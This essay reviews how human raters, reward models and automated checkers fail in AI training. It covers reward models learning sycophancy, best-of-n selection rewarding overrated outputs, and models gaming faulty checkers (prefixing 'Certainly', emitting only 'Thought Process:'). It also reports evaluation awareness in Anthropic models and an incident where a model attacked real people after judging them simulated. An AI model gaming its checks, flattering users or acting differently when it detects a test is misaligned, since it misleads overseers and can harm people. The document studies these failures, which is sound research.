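Asking raters to explain their choices is a poor substitute for feedback. Wu had 50 online participants choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. In 200 cases, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of the swaps, and some praised the rejected answer in detail. They weren't experts, and their original choices may have been right, but the result means that a fluent justification is weak evidence of a considered judgment.

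### A reward model is a model of the judge

A reward model learns to predict people's ratings, so it copies the judge, as did the formulas that Goldberg fitted to psychologists' diagnoses. In lens model terms, it is more consistent than the judge but gives each cue the same weight as the judge does.

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers and mistakenly choose the worse one in a random 20% of pairs. They still choose the better answer most of the time, so with enough examples a reward model can learn what makes answers better and then choose more accurately than the raters who trained it.

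Experiments support this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models after replacing some of the human labels with random ones, then tested them on a standard benchmark where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 72% with three quarters replaced and 53% with all of them replaced. Shifting the ratings uniformly up or down made almost no difference, as expected, because a reward model learns from differences between answers, so level noise largely cancels when the same rater judges both.

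Labeling errors do more damage when they fall on close calls. Wu found that reversing 10% of labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of labels that were closest calls nearly destroyed the model's ability to separate good answers from bad, while reversing the clearest 30% left most of that ability intact. Real raters err most often on close calls, so experiments that spread errors evenly probably overstate how well training tolerates them. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, and real raters would get at least some of the close calls right.

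Bias is different because more examples only make a model learn it more precisely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias on certain prompts, and that a reward model will probably learn it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze one such bias. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose that, other things being equal, raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. In the usual model of paired comparisons, this gives agreement a score advantage of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. In an idealized version of training,

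new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × score advantage)

where β is how strongly training favors high scores. Here each unit of β multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the system starts by agreeing with false beliefs 20% of the time, it will agree 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10. Training can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into a nearly universal habit.

Shapira and colleagues looked for this advantage in public reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the system's answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. The experiment doesn't prove that raters caused the problem, since a reward model may also fail to distinguish correct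 answers from wrong ones.

A reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences, can also add errors that most people wouldn't make. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied surface features of answers one at a time and found that such models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper traced these biases to patterns in the training data. If answers with a certain feature are often preferred for other reasons, a model may learn to reward the feature itself.

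### Choosing the best-rated output

In most studies of experts, the cases are selected independently of the judges' errors. When someone generates many outputs and keeps the one with the highest rating, the selection depends partly on those errors, because an output can get a high rating by being good or by being overrated.

Suppose a supervisor picks the highest-rated of 100 AI outputs. The outputs' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.3, about that of one psychiatrist rating a chatbot or one reviewer rating a grant proposal. True differences then make up 30% of the variance in ratings, so the ratings have a variance of 1 / 0.3 = 3.33 and a standard deviation of 1.83. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen output's rating will average 2.5 × 1.83 = 4.6 points above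 the mean. On average, only 30% of that lead, about 1.4 points, reflects better quality, and the other 3.2 points are luck.

| Outputs to choose from | Winner's average rating | Winner's average true quality | True quality with perfect ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

If the errors are random, choosing from more outputs still helps, but the ratings increasingly overstate how much. Rating the winner again would reveal this, since the new ratings would average 1.4. Rating each of the 100 outputs three times and choosing the one with the highest average would raise the winner's true quality to about 1.9.

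Suppose the same 3.2 points come from a taste for flattery that all the raters share. If flattery is harmless and unrelated to quality, the winner's true quality is still 1.4, so a single round of selection does no more damage than before. But new raters would also rate the winner at 4.6, so averaging more ratings wouldn't remove the error. Training on the winners would also make the system more flattering, because flattery, unlike a lucky rating, is a property of the text that the system can learn to reproduce. If each point of flattery also makes an answer half a point worse, the winner's quality is 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.2, slightly worse than that of an average output.

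Shapira and colleagues observed this kind of selection. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward model gave higher scores to agreement, and reduced it on prompts where the model gave higher scores to correction.

Wu used a reward model to pick the best answer from a set of candidates. The model had been trained on labels that carried no information because half of them had been reversed. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 64, the winner's score from this model kept rising, but a second reward model, trained on the original labels, scored the winners no higher than random picks. The second model is only a stand-in for true quality. Still, a developer who watched only the first model's scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

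Like AI systems, students and grant applicants learn what their judges like. But a student gets a few dozen grades a year, while a developer can score millions of outputs and adjust the system after each batch.

### Random and systematic errors in training

To measure the damage from errors in checking, researchers need to know the right answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) therefore trained two language models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program checked the answers and rewarded correct ones. With a perfect checker, the models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%. The researchers then added different errors to the checker.

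| Checker's error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | Slower, but similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower, but similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers that are close to correct | Stalls at a lower accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to nearly zero |

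Wrongly rejecting good answers did little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to add repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

Wrongly accepting bad answers was worse. When any answer containing "Certainly" earned the reward, the model learned to add the word to the start of every answer. All its answers then got the same reward, so it had nothing more to learn from, but it kept its correct reasoning. When the word was "python", the model began to write imitation computer code and make up the output, which destroyed its ability to do the arithmetic.

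The checkers' initial error rates didn't predict how much harm they did. A checker that accepted nearly correct answers on only one side, such as those slightly too high, made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides. But it did more harm, probably because it pushed the model steadily in one direction.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found the same contrast across 58 studies of automated checkers. In one study, a model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. But another model collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%.

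Systematic errors also do damage when nobody planted them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, an AI judge tended to approve answers that opened with words that usually introduce reasoning. The model being trained learned to exploit this, and 94% of its outputs consisted only of "Thought Process:".

A human rater would notice an empty answer, so these experiments overstate how easily a model could fool people. Human biases, such as a preference for confident or agreeable answers, are harder to notice. In either case, an error rate averaged over existing answers is a poor guide to the judge's reliability, because training changes which answers the judge will see.

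### When the model recognizes a test

English examiners don't know which answers are seeds, but an AI system may recognize a test and behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for this inside its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts from a safety audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

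A model can also mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute in which an earlier Anthropic model, during a security test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people.

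Good behavior in a test the model recognizes is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing in the test was real.

### Too hard to judge and too much to read

An examiner normally knows more than the student, but an AI system may know more than the person who rates it. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI checker that worked without an answer key. It rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% when a stronger model produced them, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were more plausible. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Human raters may fail in the same way. Journal reviewers found only about a third of the major errors planted in medical papers, even though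 the material was at their own level.

AI systems also produce far more than people can read. The scientists who judged AI-written peer reviews took nearly ten minutes per criticism. At that rate, one person would need about 80 working years to judge a million outputs. If reviewers instead check a random sample of 1,000, and 100 of the million contain a dangerous fault, the sample has a 90% chance of including none of them. Peer review and double marking don't face this problem, because every paper or script gets at least one reader.

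Developers therefore often use one AI system to monitor another. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let such monitors catch bad behavior are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### What is easier with AI

A developer can have an AI system answer the same question 50 times and send the answers to different raters, which separates variation in the system's work from variation in the ratings. A court can't repeat a defendant's sentencing this way. Researchers can also produce answers that differ in only one respect, as in the tests of surface features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Some files in the Second Circuit study also differed in a single fact, but each judge could read only a few dozen. A reward model can score thousands of altered answers in minutes, so its biases are easier to measure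 than a person's.

Developers can also easily insert items with known answers, as exam boards do with seeds. Even a few reliable checks may help. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker in one training step out of ten, most of the stalled training recovered, but they had to use it in every other step to prevent a collapse. The models usually kept the behavior that exploited the faulty checker, but learned to combine it with correct answers.

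Machines can check some work completely. Mathematicians can write proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a computer then verifies each step, so nobody has to rely on a referee to find gaps. But Lean verifies only that the proof establishes the statement as written. If someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes but mistakenly writes "two odd numbers", Lean will accept a valid proof of that trivial statement. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, though this is usually much less work than checking a long proof.

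That remaining step can often go wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings, including trivially true statements and statements that nobody could prove. Other automatic checks are weaker still. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from a well-known programming benchmark, an attacker found a fix known to be wrong that passed all the tests. Common mathematics checkers, by contrast, reject correct answers. Depending on the settings, they accepted 54% to 95% of answers mathematically identical to the official one.

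### Consistent judges are not necessarily accurate

Automated judges can be extremely consistent and still agree poorly with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small language models score the same responses three times each. One gave identical scores 97.3% of the time and the other 92.3%, but their scores correlated only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human ratings. Noise in the human ratings can't easily explain correlations this low. Even if a single person's ratings had a reliability of just 0.1, a model's scores could correlate as high as 0.71 with the average of nine.

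That excuse is stronger in the human rights study. Three AI judges agreed with each other much more than the annotators did on comprehensiveness (0.41 versus 0.09), but correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the annotators' average. The study concludes that the AI judges consistently followed a pattern of their own rather than human judgment. But if one annotator's reliability is 0.09, the average of three annotators is only about 0.23 reliable, and even a perfect judge could correlate with it at only about 0.48. The AI judges may therefore have captured a good part of what the annotators had in common.

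*APRES* compared automated judges with the NeurIPS committees, which had disagreed on about a quarter of papers. Four language models each ranked papers by comparing many pairs, and the top 25% counted as accepted. Many pairs of models disagreed less often than the human committees had, especially pairs from the same family. But some pairs from different families disagreed on more than the 37.5% of papers expected from random choice at this acceptance rate, so the two models in such a pair cannot both be reliable at recognizing good papers.

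The study also measured a model's consistency by running the same model twice, which is like asking one committee to review the papers again. NeurIPS compared two committees of different people. A fixed acceptance rate also removes one source of disagreement, because no model can accept a larger share of papers than another.

The study also did not compare the rankings with the papers' true quality. Papers that the models ranked higher were more likely to have been accepted by the conferences, but those decisions were themselves unreliable. The researchers also used citations as a standard, and searched for the set of review questions whose scores best predicted them. The best set's predictions were off by an average of 1.92 citations per paper. Papers in the dataset averaged 2.07 citations by the measure used, so predicting zero for every paper would have been almost as accurate, unless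 the test papers had more citations than the rest.
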